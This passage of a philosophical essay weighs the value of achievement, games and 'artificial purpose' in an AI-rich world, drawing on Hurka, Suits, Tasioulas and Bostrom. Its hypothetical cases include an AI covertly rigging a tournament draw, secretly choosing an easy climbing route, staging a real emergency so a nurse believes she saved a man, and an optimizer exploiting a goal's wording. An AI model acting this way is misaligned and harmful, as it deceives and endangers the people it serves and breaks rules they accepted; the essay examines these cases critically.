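He illustrates the value of difficulty with a calculation. Each goal that someone achieves without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 in total. If four of the goals instead lead to two larger ones, and those two lead to one at the top, the total is 17, because the bottom four are worth 1 each, the middle two 3 each, and the top one 7.

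This sum is the same whether a designer or a glacier put the obstacles there. But it also doesn't reveal some kinds of staging. Ines goes through the same steps in a tournament whose seating plan the AI chose based on a forecast, so she gets the same total.

Tasioulas disagrees with Hurka and holds that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. If Tasioulas is right, a staged game may keep most of its value for someone who simply enjoys playing, though Ines wanted to win the championship.

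Suits's rules restrict what the *player* may do. If a friend secretly tilts the green so that a golfer's ball rolls into the hole, the golfer has still used only permitted means. Sports therefore add rules for everybody else, such as who may touch the course and how officials make the draw. If the rules of Ines's championship require a random draw, an AI that picks the seating plan by forecast has broken them, even if no inspector could tell. If Ines knowingly accepted those rules and her goal is to win under them, she hasn't reached that goal.

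Sports already have a partial authorship condition, and people have spent a long time closing its loopholes as competitors found them. Novels have no rulebook, so Ruth would have to write the rules herself.

### Purposes made to order

Bostrom expects people to do something like this on a large scale. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview about his book *Deep Utopia*, he asks what people would do if machines could do everything better. One of his answers is *artificial purpose*, in which people could set themselves arbitrary goals that include limits on the means they may use, as golfers do. Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), adds that on Bostrom's account an AI could design the challenges for them.

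The goal "get the ball into the hole using only a club" resembles the authorship condition because it also restricts how the result comes about. But the golfer sets that limit for herself and doesn't want to get around it. An optimizer aimed at her success and given the same goal searches for every method the wording allows.

An openly designed challenge can be as good a test of skill as one that nobody designed. An indoor climbing wall can be harder than a cliff, and a climber who gets to the top has really climbed it. She also knows that somebody set the route, so she isn't mistaken about what she has done, unlike a man who climbs a route that an AI secretly chose because his long arms would make it easy.

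But some achievements are valuable partly because of what they produce. Hurka borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about someone who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his efforts are worth more than if it had sunk, and Hurka thinks some of this extra value is in the activity itself. Games lack this value because nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole. Farming and medicine would lack it too if anyone could produce food or cure diseases by pressing a button. Hurka concludes that a perfect world can't contain the good of producing something valuable that wouldn't otherwise exist.

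This explains much of what is wrong with the rescue that an AI staged for a nurse. A training exercise could have tested the same skills, and she would have known it was an exercise. The staged emergency led her to believe that a man was alive because of her, when only the AI's plan had put him in danger.

Perfect prediction could also diminish even an honest contest. *Book Review* describes a hypothetical computer that could work out from someone's genes and training exactly how much weight they will lift. Weightlifting would then mostly test who could follow a programme without missing a day. Football might be less affected, since gusts of wind would still leave some doubt about the result. So an AI that designs challenges should perhaps keep its forecasts private, or not make them.

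Bostrom recognizes that artificial purposes may seem fake, and he looks for real ones. If a friend you care about wants you to do something without help, you have a real reason to do it yourself, and a machine can't do it for you. He thinks many traditions work like this, since a family that sends robots to perform its rituals hasn't kept them up. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote their friend's wedding speech, however good it was.

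People can also create such reasons deliberately. *Book Review* describes one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and calls this kind of solution a little gimmicky. It does seem gimmicky, because the pledge exists only to give the climber something to do. When a town already cares about its football team, the players have a reason that nobody had to invent.

If an AI can write novels, Ruth's project starts to look like one of Suits's games. Readers can have as many good books as they want, and she chooses the slow way of adding one more. She would still get the difficulty and pleasure of writing, but the world might not need the result. Her sister, though, may have wanted to read a book by Ruth since they were children, and only Ruth can write that one. An AI could create such a wish in a stranger, but if it told Ruth it had done so, she might feel silly writing for him.
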